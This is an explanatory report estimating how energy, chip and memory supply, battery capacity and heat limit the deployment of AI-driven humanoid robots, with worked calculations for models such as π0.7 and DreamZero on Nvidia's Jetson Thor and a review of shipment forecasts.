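# Hardware limits on how many intelligent robots can be deployed: energy, chip scaling and data transmission

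## What has to be estimated

A general-purpose robot can carry out an instruction given in ordinary language in a room it has never been in. It depends on a large AI model that runs repeatedly, often a few times a second, for as long as the robot works. Running a trained model is called *inference*. Inference uses chips, memory and electricity, as well as a network connection if the computer is outside the robot. The supply of each is limited, which raises the question of whether hardware would keep capable AI out of most of the robots people might want, even if the software worked.

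Robot software mostly doesn't work without human help yet. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, ranks robots' autonomy from level 0, where a person steers every movement, to level 5, where the robot can handle any situation. Today's best general models reach level 3. At that level the robot follows instructions through a task of several steps, but someone has to be ready to step in. A level 4 robot does long jobs with nobody on site, and the survey found no evidence of sustained, unattended work at that level across a broad domain. Chips and power may therefore have little to do with why useful robots are scarce today. Hardware limits will matter much more once the software problem is solved, because people would then want enormous numbers of robots.

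Some of these limits apply to a single machine. Its battery holds a limited amount of energy, its computer has to shed heat from inside a closed body, and its torso has limited space. It also has to react faster than a chatbot, because a robot that takes ten seconds to respond to a falling cup will miss it. These limits determine whether a robot of a given ability is possible at all. *Where Does a Robot Think* (Chiam, Fong and Shan, 2026), an analysis for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that one of Nvidia's current datacenter processors draws 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, while a whole humanoid in normal motion draws a few hundred watts. A model that needs such a processor can't run inside a humanoid, regardless of how much electricity the grid can supply.

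Other limits apply only to the fleet, meaning all the robots whose combined demand is in question, and these limits determine how many robots there can be. One robot draws a few hundred watts, which is less than a hairdryer uses. No grid operator would notice one more robot, but they would notice a billion more.

### The fleet bound

For any one resource, the largest possible fleet is the supply available to robots divided by what one robot needs. Since every robot needs all the resources at once, the scarcest one sets the total. In words, the largest number of robots is the smallest of supply divided by need per robot, taken over electricity, chips, memory and network capacity:

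N = min( E/e, C/c, M/m, B/b )

The capital letters stand for the supplies of electricity (E), chips (C), memory (M) and network capacity (B), and the lowercase letters stand for the amount of each that one robot needs.

Suppose a country can spare 600 megawatts for robots that draw 300 watts each, which is enough for two million robots. If chip makers can supply computers for only 500,000 of them, at most 500,000 robots can be deployed, and building another power station would not raise that limit.

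"Supply" in the formula has to mean what is left for robots after other buyers have bid, and robot computers already compete with datacenter processors for the same production lines. Chip supply also has to be added up over several years, because a robot uses electricity as it runs but keeps its chip for years. A yearly output of ten million chips that last five years can support a fleet of fifty million robots. Spare network capacity in Ohio is of no use to a robot in Lagos, so the last ratio has to be calculated separately for each place.

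The formula also gives only an upper limit, and the real fleet could stay well below it because the robots' bodies have to be built. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note on how fast robots might multiply, estimates that even after engineers had developed a perfect humanoid, factories would need years to produce millions. Chiam and colleagues expect most of the money to go into robots and factories rather than computing. If they are right, the supply of motors and gearboxes could limit the fleet while chips were still plentiful.

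The biggest complication is that the needs in the formula aren't fixed, because designers can relax one limit by tightening another. Moving the computer off the robot is the most important example. According to Chiam and colleagues, a humanoid's onboard computer draws 40 to 130 watts, while a robot that sent its camera images to a datacenter could use a 20 to 30 watt board for perception and wireless. The battery would last longer, but the robot would depend on a network, and the datacenter would need power for the computing it took over. A bigger battery allows a longer shift but makes the body heavier to move. A smaller model reduces every need but makes the robot less capable. Since a limit that looks fatal for one design may matter little for another, one should work out the bound separately for each workable design and take the best result.

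Supply and need also change over time, so any bound has to specify the date it applies to. For decades, each generation of chips has done more work per unit of energy than the last, though some writers argue that this improvement will soon end.

### Units, and two kinds of robot model

Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy. It is measured in watts (W), and one watt is one joule per second. Batteries and electricity bills use the watt-hour, the energy that a one-watt device uses in an hour, or 3,600 joules. A 2 kilowatt-hour (kWh) battery can supply 300 watts for six hours and forty minutes.

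Computation is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Dividing that speed by the chip's power consumption gives its energy efficiency in FLOP per joule (FLOP/J), which is often the first figure to check for a robot because its battery stores a limited amount of energy. A chip that achieved a trillion FLOP/J would perform 100 trillion FLOP/s on 100 watts.

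A chip's efficiency figure means little without the number format. A chip can store each number in 16 bits, or less precisely in 8 or 4, and the less precise formats use less energy per operation. Comparing one chip's 4-bit figure with another's 16-bit figure therefore overstates the first chip's relative efficiency.

Besides doing arithmetic, the chip also has to spend time fetching the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, from memory. *Memory bandwidth* is how many bytes per second the chip can read from memory. A model with 5 billion parameters, the size of Physical Intelligence's current robot model π0.7, fills 5 gigabytes at 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter. If the chip has to fetch all of them on each run, ten runs a second require at least 50 gigabytes per second of bandwidth, however fast the chip can multiply.

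Two kinds of model now lead the field, and they use these resources differently. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. A world action model (WAM) generates video of the predicted future together with the actions. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* explains that WAMs are appealing because they can learn which action leads to a useful next state, while a VLA learns only which action suits the present view. But generating video takes a lot of computation, because a WAM starts from random noise and removes it in steps, each of which can take a full pass through the model.

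Each run of either kind of model produces an *action chunk*, a short sequence of movements, so the model doesn't have to run again for every movement. The robot carries out one chunk while the model computes the next. In a test by Chiam and colleagues with DreamZero, a WAM from Nvidia, each chunk covered 1.6 seconds.

Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, describes developers already building world models into existing VLAs. If that becomes the norm, estimates that assume a plain VLA will probably be too low.

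### The example robot

It helps to carry one machine through all the arithmetic. The example robot is a humanoid with these properties:

- a battery of 2 kWh
- an average draw of 300 W, of which the computer takes 100 W
- a working day of 16 hours

The first two lines are within the ranges that Chiam and colleagues give for real humanoids: about 2 kWh of storage, a few hundred watts in normal motion (a kilowatt or two at peak), and 40 to 130 watts for the Jetson Thor, Nvidia's computer for robots. The sixteen hours are an assumption, equal to two human shifts, and a robot that tidies a flat might work far less.

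Based on these figures, the robot uses 4.8 kWh a day, excluding charging losses. That is 2.4 full batteries, so it has to stop at least twice during its working day to recharge or swap batteries. The computer uses 1.6 kWh, a third of the total.

The estimates should cover fleets of one million and one billion robots, because a supply that is ample for the first can be far too small for the second. A million is roughly the scale of current industry plans. Tesla is aiming for a capacity of a million humanoids a year at its plant in Fremont, California, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, expects large-scale production around the end of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026). A billion is a figure that long-range forecasters often use.

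### How many humanoids there are now

There are very few humanoid robots. In 2025, 16,000 were installed worldwide, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. China made about 90% of the world's humanoids that year, some 12,800 machines according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China. MERICS puts annual production of industrial robots, most of them fixed arms that do one job, at 556,000.

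Shipments have grown fast since then. Counterpoint's latest count is more than 16,000 humanoid robots shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, as DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reported in December. Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 for the full year.

Counts of humanoid robot shipments differ considerably. Counterpoint counted 22,000 for the first half of 2026, while *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) cites another firm's count of 19,100 and a Chinese industry alliance's count of over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) describes an industry report with an even higher count.

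Much of the disagreement probably comes from different definitions of a humanoid. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan's figure for the same six months was 36,000, but EconoTimes' *Musk Sees 100 Million Humanoid Robots by 2031* (2026) notes that this total included small, wheeled and pre-programmed machines. Only 6,000, a sixth of the total, were full-size humanoids with AI of the relevant kind, similar to the example robot. Most humanoids are also not doing ordinary work yet. According to Counterpoint Research, over 60% of first-half shipments went to entertainment, research and producing training data, compared with 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics.

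Counterpoint's 2025 figure plus its 2026 projection, with a small allowance for earlier years, gives a world stock of about 70,000 robots at the end of 2026. Reaching a million would take about 14 times that stock, and reaching a billion would take about 14,000 times, or nearly 14 doublings.

### Forecasts of a billion

Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025), the best-known long-range forecast, estimates that more than one billion humanoid robots will be in use by 2050, with slow adoption until the mid-2030s. The investment bank sells advice to investors, and the article ends by sending readers to its advisers for the full report, so the bank has something to gain from excitement about humanoids. CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026) reports that the bank kept its estimate of one billion and put the market at $7.5 trillion, up from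 $5 trillion a year earlier, but warned of excess capacity after a research trip to Shenzhen.

Bank of America, which has a similar interest, goes further. Its analysts forecast 3 billion humanoids by 2060, according to *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They also expected 90,000 shipments in 2026, nearly double Counterpoint's projection, though that figure would look about right by the broadest Chinese counts.

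The two banks disagree about what the robots would be used for. Morgan Stanley puts about 90% of them in industrial and commercial work and only 80 million in homes, while Bank of America puts 62% in homes. This affects the fleet bound because a factory can install its own wireless network and an on-site computer, while a household robot has to use whatever connection the household has and may well be idle for most of the day.

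Musk is the most aggressive forecaster and has the most direct interest. In May 2026 he predicted at least 100 million humanoids within five years, and perhaps a billion. BNN Bloomberg's *Elon Musk’s robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet* (2026) describes him as betting Tesla's future growth on them. According to Lichtenberg, Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist who co-founded iRobot, has called Musk's vision of domestic robots "pure fantasy thinking" and expects successful robots to have wheels and not to look human. Even if Brooks is right about the wheels, the estimate would not change very much, because a wheeled robot would probably use less energy to move but would need much the same computer.

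These forecasts can be compared by how often the stock of humanoids would have to double, starting from 70,000. Morgan Stanley's forecast of a billion by 2050 requires a doubling about every 21 months. Musk's lower figure, 100 million by the end of 2031, requires one in less than every six months. At the growth Counterpoint projects for 2026, annual shipments double roughly every seven months, so Musk's forecast requires even faster growth for five years, while the industry becomes far larger. Morgan Stanley's could still be met after a severe slowdown. Forethought estimates that the last doubling of the stock of robots of all kinds took six years, and guesses that the next ones might take about a year each with abundant AI labour to run the factories. At that rate, there would be a billion humanoids around 2040.

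## How much computing one robot needs

How much chip capacity and memory one robot needs depends largely on how many parameters its model has, how much data the cameras feed into it, how many passes through the network each action chunk takes, and how many chunks the robot needs per second.

### From camera images to operations

A robot model takes in data as *tokens*, which are lists of numbers that each represent a small piece of the input, such as part of a word or a patch of an image. In *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens for π0, an early VLA from Physical Intelligence, on a robot with two arms and three cameras. Each camera image becomes 256 tokens, so three images make 768. A short instruction adds about 32, for a total of about 800.

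Each token costs roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. For one pass through the network, then:

operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

π0's main network has 2 billion parameters, so 800 tokens take about 3.2 trillion FLOP. A vision encoder with 400 million parameters, which turns the images into tokens, adds 0.6 trillion. The movements come from a separate *action expert* of 300 million parameters. It works on only 50 tokens, one for each action in the chunk, but it makes ten passes because it removes the noise in ten steps. That adds another 0.3 trillion, which brings one run to about 4 trillion FLOP.

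The newer π0.7 is larger, with a main network of 4 billion parameters and an action expert of 860 million that takes five denoising steps (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*, 2026). With an assumed input of 1,000 tokens, which allows for three cameras and a longer prompt, one run takes about 8.4 trillion FLOP. Most of the company's robots carry out 50 actions a second and switch to a new chunk after 15 or 25, so the model runs 2 to 3.3 times a second and needs 17 to 28 trillion FLOP/s.

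Nvidia's Jetson Thor can perform 517 trillion 8-bit operations per second at peak, according to *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025). The arithmetic needed to run π0.7 would take about a twentieth of the capacity of the example robot's computer. In practice, much less capacity is left over than this suggests, partly because fetching the parameters often takes longer than multiplying them, and partly because the robot has other software to run.

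### A slow layer and a fast layer

Motors need new commands far more often than a large model can run, so many robots split the work between two layers. As Chiam and colleagues explain, a planning layer analyzes the scene and plans the robot's next actions a few times a second, while a smaller action layer turns the plan into motor commands hundreds of times a second. The action layer keeps following the latest plan until the next one arrives, so a slight delay in planning does little harm, but a late motor command can spoil the movement.

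π0.7 has a version of this arrangement. A high-level model writes the next subtask, such as "open the fridge door". An optional image model, with 14 billion parameters, draws what the cameras should see once the robot has done it. The main model uses the text and the pictures to produce action chunks, and a simple controller carries them out.

In π0.7 the slow layer can use more computing than the fast layer, even though the fast layer runs more often. Ai and colleagues report that drawing each set of pictures takes 1.25 seconds on four H100s, an earlier generation of Nvidia's datacenter processor. The system draws a new set at least every four seconds, which keeps the equivalent of more than one H100 busy all the time. The main model takes 38 to 127 milliseconds per run on a single H100, so at two to 3.3 runs a second it uses between 8% and 42% of one. Leaving out the pictures would save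 at least three quarters of this computing, but the robot would follow complicated instructions less well.

### Why robot models are small

Most leading robot models have between 5 billion parameters, like π0.7, and 14 billion, like DreamZero, while the largest language models have trillions. Chiam and colleagues attribute the difference to robotics companies choosing the hardware first. They start with the computer they can afford to put in every robot, then build a model that runs fast enough on it, whereas language-model companies train the best model they can and then find the hardware to run it. Robot training data is also scarce, so a much larger model might not have enough to learn from.

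Jiang and colleagues calculated how π0's speed falls as the model grows. A Thor could run the original, with 2.7 billion parameters, 19 times a second. The rate drops to 3.9 at 9.1 billion parameters and to 2.1 at 16.7 billion, which is barely enough for a robot that needs a new chunk twice a second. At 16 bits per parameter, a version with 81 billion parameters would not fit in Thor's 128 gigabytes of memory, but a B100, a datacenter processor, could run it 9.6 times a second.

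Robot models may not stay this small. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which introduced DreamZero, found that larger video models predicted the future better and that the robot then acted better. In October, *Startup Releases 50-Billion-Parameter Physical General Foundation Model For Instant Robot Intelligence* (Koetsier, 2026) reported on a startup's model with 50 billion parameters. Present sizes probably reflect hardware limits at least as much as what the tasks require, so an estimate for the 2030s that assumes 5 billion parameters could easily be too low.

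### Memory or arithmetic

Thor can read 273 gigabytes per second from its memory, enough to go through the 5 gigabytes of an 8-bit π0.7 about 55 times a second. It has to read the whole model once per pass, whether the pass handles one token or a thousand. Because the chip can fetch and multiply at the same time, a pass takes as long as the slower of the two:

time per pass = max( 2 × parameters × tokens / arithmetic speed, bytes of parameters / memory bandwidth )

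Engineers call this a roofline calculation. On Thor, fetching the parameters from memory and doing the arithmetic take equally long at about 950 tokens. Memory limits the speed below that number, and arithmetic limits it above. The number format doesn't change the crossover, because halving the bits doubles both the chip's arithmetic speed and the number of parameters it can fetch per second.

The table applies the formula to three kinds of model, using 8-bit numbers and Thor's peak rates. The assumed token counts are 200 per chunk for a model that generates chunks token by token and 3,000 per pass for DreamZero. DreamZero makes 32 passes because each of its 16 denoising steps takes two.

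| Model or part | Tokens per pass | Passes per chunk | Memory time per pass | Arithmetic time per pass | Shortest time per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-by-token VLA, 5 billion parameters | 1 | 200 | 18 ms | 0.02 ms | 3.7 s |
| π0.7, main network | 1,000 | 1 | 15 ms | 15 ms | 15 ms |
| π0.7, action expert | 50 | 5 | 3.2 ms | 0.2 ms | 16 ms |
| DreamZero | 3,000 | 32 | 51 ms | 162 ms | 5.2 s |

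The token-by-token model is far too slow, and faster arithmetic would not help because the chip's arithmetic units are already idle 99.9% of the time. π0.7 takes 31 milliseconds to run both parts, well under the 300 milliseconds available before the next chunk is due. Of these models, only DreamZero would benefit from faster arithmetic.

The number of passes a model makes through its network affects its running time much more than the network's size does. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-HWBench*, timed 18 open models on a Thor and found that one run took from 77 milliseconds to 6.3 seconds. The number of parameters explained only 9% of the variation. The slowest model, VLA-0, writes out 208 tokens one after another and took 53 times as long as GR00T N1.7, a model of similar size that removes noise from a whole chunk at once.

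Denoising a chunk of movements still leaves most of Thor's arithmetic capacity unused. For one typical operation in the action expert, *rMuscle* (2026) gives 1.1 microseconds for arithmetic and 29.6 microseconds for reading memory. *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026) finds that memory would still be the limit if Thor worked on 20 alternative chunks at once. A robot could use the spare capacity to generate several possible movements and choose the best.

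Nvidia's claims about its Jetson T3000, due in early 2027, also suggest that arithmetic is not the bottleneck. The board has the same memory bandwidth as the current Thor, but its advertised 4-bit peak is 865 trillion operations per second, well under half of Thor's 2,070 trillion. Nvidia says it runs language, vision and robot models about as fast as the current Thor, according to 智东西's *英伟达推出全新Jetson Thor计算机，搭配智能体技能，大幅压缩机器人内存使用量* (2026).

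Researchers appear to disagree about whether memory or arithmetic limits models that work by denoising, mostly because these models denoise very different numbers of tokens. π0.5, from the generation before π0.7, denoises a few dozen action tokens, while a video model denoises thousands. In the survey *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge*, Grover, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) say that arithmetic limits denoising models and memory limits token-by-token VLAs. Xu and colleagues, however, found that memory limits the denoising in π0.5 and GR00T. *Beyond LLM Serving* (2026) reports a similar difference between models on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. Memory was the limit for 58% of π0.5's processor time, while arithmetic was the limit for 77% of the time in Cosmos-Policy, which generates video.

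Whether arithmetic or memory limits a model's speed also depends on the chip. Thor's memory is unusually slow for its arithmetic speed because it is the low-power kind. On an H100, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 300 tokens, so the 800 tokens of a π0 input keep the arithmetic units fully busy there but not on Thor. A designer who tunes a model on a datacenter processor can therefore end up reducing arithmetic when memory is the limit on the robot.

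### Tests on onboard computers

Calculations like these assume that the software wastes nothing, and they can't show how much delay a robot tolerates before it starts dropping things. In March 2026, Pohland, Foukas and colleagues from Berkeley and Microsoft measured both in *Offload or Overload*, using three robots: the Stretch 3, a wheeled machine with one arm; the TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled machine without arms; and a pair of inexpensive SO-101 tabletop arms.

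The robots had to do five jobs, each with its own software:

- build a map labelled with the objects in a room
- answer a question about the room, such as whether a door is open
- get round a corner without hitting an unexpected obstacle
- pass a roll of tape from one arm to the other and put it in a box within 70 seconds, using π0.5
- grab a frying pan, using DreamZero on recorded video

The researchers ran each job on three Jetson boards that a robot could carry (the Orin Nano with 8 gigabytes of memory, the AGX Orin with 32, and Thor with 128). They compared the results with those from an A100, an older datacenter processor, reached over a nearly perfect network connection. They also measured battery drain and tried worse networks.

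The smaller boards had too little memory, even before speed was considered. DreamZero alone needed more than 120 gigabytes, and the other models and the operating system together needed about 50. A robot could in principle load each model only when needed, but every swap would take many seconds.

On the tape task and the frying pan, the times per chunk and success rates were:

| Computer | π0.5, time per chunk | Tape task success | DreamZero, time per chunk |
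|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 60 ms | 80% | 6.2 s |
| Thor | 144 ms | 80% | 19.3 s |
| AGX Orin | 440 ms | 30% | does not fit |

On the Orin, the arms often finished one chunk before the next was ready, so they moved jerkily, stopping and starting. They failed mostly at picking up the tape and handing it over, where a few centimetres matter. Thor took more than twice as long as the A100 to produce each chunk, but the success rate did not fall, presumably because the next chunk still arrived in time. Once a computer can reliably produce each chunk before the robot finishes the previous one, a faster computer helps little.

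Rare long delays can matter as much as the average delay. In the obstacle test, the robot succeeded every time with Thor and the AGX Orin but only 70% of the time with the Nano. Map updates on the Nano took about as long on average as on the other boards, but the slowest took up to half a second, long enough for the robot to hit something.

These percentages come from only 20 attempts each at a single task. Sixteen successes out of 20 are consistent with a true success rate of about 58% to 92%, and six out of 20 with about 15% to 52%. The ranges don't overlap, so Orin is almost certainly worse at the tape task. The tie between Thor and the A100 is less informative, because a difference of ten or fifteen percentage points could easily go undetected in 20 attempts.

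Pohland and colleagues say DreamZero has to produce each chunk of motion in under a second, but it took 19.3 seconds on Thor. Each chunk covers only 1.6 seconds, so the robot would stand still most of the time. Better software can make the model much faster. Ye and colleagues cut its time from 5.7 seconds to 150 milliseconds by running it on two GB200 processors, using 4-bit numbers for most of the work and retraining it to need one denoising step instead of 16.

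It is hard to say how fast the improved version would run on a Thor. By the formula above, a single denoising step would take 0.3 seconds at 8 bits. Scaling from real hardware suggests around three seconds per chunk, since Chiam and colleagues put two GB200s at about twenty times the computing power of a Thor. At three seconds, Thor would be too slow by a factor of two, down from the factor of twelve suggested by the 19.3 seconds. The difference matters because WAMs are spreading. Docca (2026) reported in *Practice Makes Precise* that Nvidia presented new ones at a robotics conference in November.

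### Misleading figures

Many bad estimates start with a chip's advertised speed. Thor's is 2,070 trillion operations per second, but it reaches that only with 4-bit numbers and when half the parameters are zeros, arranged so that the chip can skip them. Without the zeros, its peak is 1,035 trillion at 4 bits, 517 trillion at 8 bits and 258 trillion at 16 bits. Comparing the advertised speed with the needs of a 16-bit model therefore overrates the chip eightfold.

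Specialists also give different figures for Thor's peak 16-bit speed. Calculations by Jiang and colleagues imply about 400 trillion operations per second, while Xu and colleagues list 258 trillion. The difference doesn't change the conclusion here, because memory bandwidth limits π0 on Thor with either figure.

The same model can also run at very different speeds on the same chip. In tests by Xu and colleagues, π0.5 took 318 milliseconds on a Thor with standard software and 44 milliseconds with specialised software and 4-bit numbers. The 144 milliseconds that Pohland and colleagues measured lies between the two. Jiang and colleagues found that even a version of π0 written specially for the RTX 4090 reached only 73% to 83% of the theoretical limit. Work outside the AI processor can also cause delays. In the fastest version of GR00T N1.7, preparing the images on the ordinary processor took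 39% of the time.

The 4-bit version is also less precise. Xu and colleagues compared the movements produced by the 8-bit and 4-bit versions with those of the 16-bit model, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The 8-bit version scored at least 0.998, but the 4-bit version scored as low as 0.93. The 4-bit speeds are only worth quoting if the robot can still do its job with that loss of precision.

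A published speed may also be the total for several users. Maheshwari lists 12.6 tokens per second for Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on a Thor handling up to eight requests at once. At 4 bits per parameter, the model fills 35 gigabytes. Thor has to read all of it for each token and can do so about eight times a second, so a single robot would get at most about eight tokens per second.

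### Estimates from the human brain

Another way to estimate a robot's computing needs is to start from the human brain, which does everything people want from a household robot. The best-known attempt is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. One of its methods counts the signals that cross the brain's synapses, the connections between nerve cells. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each carrying perhaps one signal every one to ten seconds. If imitating the effect of each signal takes between 1 and 100 FLOP, the total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%.

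The range of the synapse estimate is too wide to guide the choice of a robot's computer. Thor's 8-bit peak is about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate runs from a fiftieth of that peak to nearly two hundred times it.

Carlsmith asked how much computing would be enough with the right software, which nobody has, so narrowing the range would not solve the problem. π0.7 uses up to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is already inside the synapse range, but it is far less capable than a person. Today's models may need far more computing than the brain to do the same task, or may be unable to do it on any computer.

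The estimates also cover only operations, but memory often limits a robot's speed. A synapse stores its own strength, whereas a conventional chip has to fetch that value from separate memory. At one byte per synapse, even the lower count of 10¹⁴ synapses would fill 100,000 gigabytes, nearly 800 times Thor's memory. Reading all that data once at Thor's bandwidth would take about six minutes.

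## What a robot's battery and size allow

The computer in a robot runs off the same battery as the motors, so it shortens the time the robot can work on one charge. That time is the energy in the battery divided by the robot's total power draw, and the time lost to the computer is the difference between this result and the same calculation without the computer's draw.

The example robot runs for 6.7 hours. Its body alone draws 200 W and would run for 10 hours, so the computer shortens the runtime by 3.3 hours. If the computing were done elsewhere, the robot would still need a 25 W board for its cameras and wireless, and it would run for 8.9 hours, a third longer than with the computer on board.

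### Current humanoids

Makers rarely publish how much power their humanoids draw, but dividing the battery's capacity by the run time gives the average. Figure's *F.03 Battery Development* lists a 2.3 kWh battery and a five-hour run time for the Figure 03. 1X's product page, *NEO*, lists 842 Wh and four hours for a home robot that weighs only 30 kg. The Chinese maker Unitree lists 972 Wh and about three hours for its 70 kg H2 Plus. The table's last column assumes that each robot's computer draws 100 W and that a 25 W board replaces it.

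| Robot | Battery | Run time | Average draw | Run time with a 25 W board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 03 | 2,300 Wh | 5 h | 460 W | 6.0 h |
| Unitree H2 Plus | 972 Wh | 3 h | 324 W | 3.9 h |
| 1X NEO | 842 Wh | 4 h | 210 W | 6.2 h |
| Example robot | 2,000 Wh | 6.7 h | 300 W | 8.9 h |

Moving the computing off the robot would lengthen NEO's run time by 56% but Figure 03's by only 19%. These percentages are rough, because Figure's five hours are for "peak performance", while NEO's four hours probably assume the lighter work of a home robot. The 100 W figure for the computer is also a guess. NEO and the H2 Plus both carry a Thor, which Nvidia rates at 40 to 130 W, so NEO's computer could use between a fifth and three fifths of the robot's total power.

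The robot's task matters at least as much. Boston Dynamics (2025) says its 90 kg Atlas runs for four hours on a charge, or two with heavy lifting, so heavy lifting roughly doubles the average power draw.

A robot with a short run time can still work a long day if it changes or charges its batteries quickly. Atlas changes its own batteries in three minutes, and according to InsideEVs it carries two packs and removes them one at a time, so it never loses power. At one change every four hours, it spends about 1% of its time changing batteries. NEO plugs itself in and gains an hour of run time from six minutes of charging. If it could always charge that fast, 16 hours of work would need 1.6 hours of charging. At the 2 kW that Figure's battery accepts, the example robot could recharge the 4.8 kWh it uses each day in 2.4 hours.

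In a factory or a home, the battery mostly limits how far a robot can get from a charger, but it is a much tighter limit on a farm or in a collapsed building.

### Light robots and heavy robots

The computer affects battery life far more in a robot that needs little energy to move. Pohland and colleagues studied this in the Stretch 3, the wheeled robot with one arm, which has a 216 Wh battery and uses 30 W for its sensors and motors. They measured how much power the Jetson boards drew while running each job, then estimated how much longer the battery would last if a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer, replaced them and only transmitted data, using about 6 W.

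With the Raspberry Pi, the robot draws 36 W in total and runs for six hours. Pohland and colleagues report that the larger boards drain robot batteries up to 160% faster. Relative to 36 W, that implies a total draw of about 94 W, including 64 W for the onboard computer, and a run time of 2.3 hours. Moving the computing elsewhere would therefore add up to 3.7 hours. The example robot would gain only 2.2 hours from the same change, even though its battery is nine times as large, because its body draws 200 W instead of 30 W.

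A given model needs the same computer whether the robot weighs 10 kg or 90 kg, but the energy for movement grows with weight. *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* (2025), which compiles measurements from people, puts the ankle's push-off power in a normal walk at 2.5 to 3.5 watts per kilogram of body weight, or 190 to 260 W for a 75 kg body and 75 to 105 W for a 30 kg one. These are bursts at one joint, so they can't be compared directly with a robot's average power draw.

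Published figures for two humanoid robots imply that, if the computer takes 100 W, the rest of NEO draws an average of about 3.7 W per kilogram and the rest of the H2 Plus about 3.2. At those rates, a walking robot's body and computer use equal amounts of energy when the robot weighs around 30 kg. This estimate is rough because it relies on only two robots and a guess about their computers' power use, and the crossover could easily be at 15 kg or 40 kg.

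The share of a robot's energy that goes to computing also depends on its speed and whether it has legs. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) points out that a humanoid spends energy on balancing even when it is idle, while a wheeled robot doesn't. A slow wheeled robot can therefore be fairly heavy and still use most of its energy for computing.

This probably explains why published estimates of computing's share differ so much. *Robot Companions* (2011) put movement at 70% to 80% of a typical robot's energy. *Energy Efficiency in Robotics Software* (2025), a review of research from 2020 to 2024, still ranked movement as the largest use of energy and computing as the second largest. But *CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) cites one report that computing took over half of the power on a four-legged robot and another that a language model dominated the energy use of a robot arm. Most robots in the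 older literature ran much smaller programs. In the example robot, the body's share is two thirds, just below the 2011 range.

### Why a humanoid can't carry a datacenter processor

With a 1.3 kW datacenter processor in place of its usual computer, the example robot would draw 1.5 kW and run for 80 minutes. Chiam and colleagues exaggerate slightly when they write that such a processor would flatten a humanoid's battery "in minutes". A robot that changed its own batteries could just about work this way, but it would use 12 in a 16-hour day.

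Heat is the harder problem. Nearly all the power a processor draws turns into heat, so the torso would have to get rid of 1.3 kW, over four times what the whole example robot draws now. If the cooling air warms by 20 °C, that takes about 54 litres of air a second, compared with four for a 100 W computer. The robot would also have to carry a pump, coolant and a radiator for the liquid cooling, and it would blow hot air at the people around it like a fan heater.

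Thor is a small computer mainly because its power budget is small. Chiam and colleagues put its computing power at about a tenth of that of a B200, one of Nvidia's current datacenter processors, and it draws about a tenth as much power. Putting a datacenter chip in the robot would therefore gain very little unless the robot could also power and cool it. Robot makers also have few small computers to choose from. 1X, which works with Nvidia, considers Thor the only product on the market that meets NEO's needs.

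### How heat limits sustained speed

Even if the battery can power a robot's computer, the computer may not sustain its speed. A chip that gets too hot lowers its clock speed, which is called *throttling*. A test of a few minutes can miss this because the metal around the chip takes time to warm up.

In *ThermE*, Lu, Wang and Liu (2026) ran a language model with 8 billion parameters for two and a half hours on an AGX Orin in a chamber at 48 °C. The chip reached 98 °C and began to slow down after 22 minutes. From 45 minutes on, the delay before the first word of each answer was 2.4 times as long as before, while each further word took only 11% longer. During that first delay the model processes its input, which takes a lot of arithmetic. A VLA does the same kind of work on every set of camera images, so the larger of the two slowdowns may well be the one that affects a hot robot. The clock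 speeds recovered only when the researchers restarted the board.

The inside of a robot's closed torso, next to warm motors, could plausibly reach 48 °C, though a room rarely does. 1X wraps NEO in a polymer lattice and a nylon suit, which makes it safer to bump into but presumably harder to cool.

In milder conditions, throttling depends on the chip and the job. In *Seeing at the Edge* (2026), a small Jetson running a vision-language model at about 14 W levelled off at 65 °C or below, well below its temperature limit. A Raspberry Pi running the model on its CPU reached its limit after 14 to 17 minutes and lost 24% of its speed. With a separate AI accelerator, the same Pi drew 6.7 W, stayed about 30 °C cooler and kept its full speed. *Thermal-Headroom Routing for Efficient Robot Perception in Extreme Heat* (2026) describes an earlier test of an AGX Orin in an outdoor enclosure at 40 °C. The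 Orin throttled under an artificial stress test but not when running an object detector, which drew about half the power.

Grover and colleagues cite a drop of up to 60% in sustained speed when a board runs several demanding programs at once. With that drop, a Thor would take 360 milliseconds to produce a π0.5 chunk, not much faster than the AGX Orin that usually failed the tape task. This is a worst case, but a robot could pass its tests in the first ten minutes and start dropping things after half an hour.

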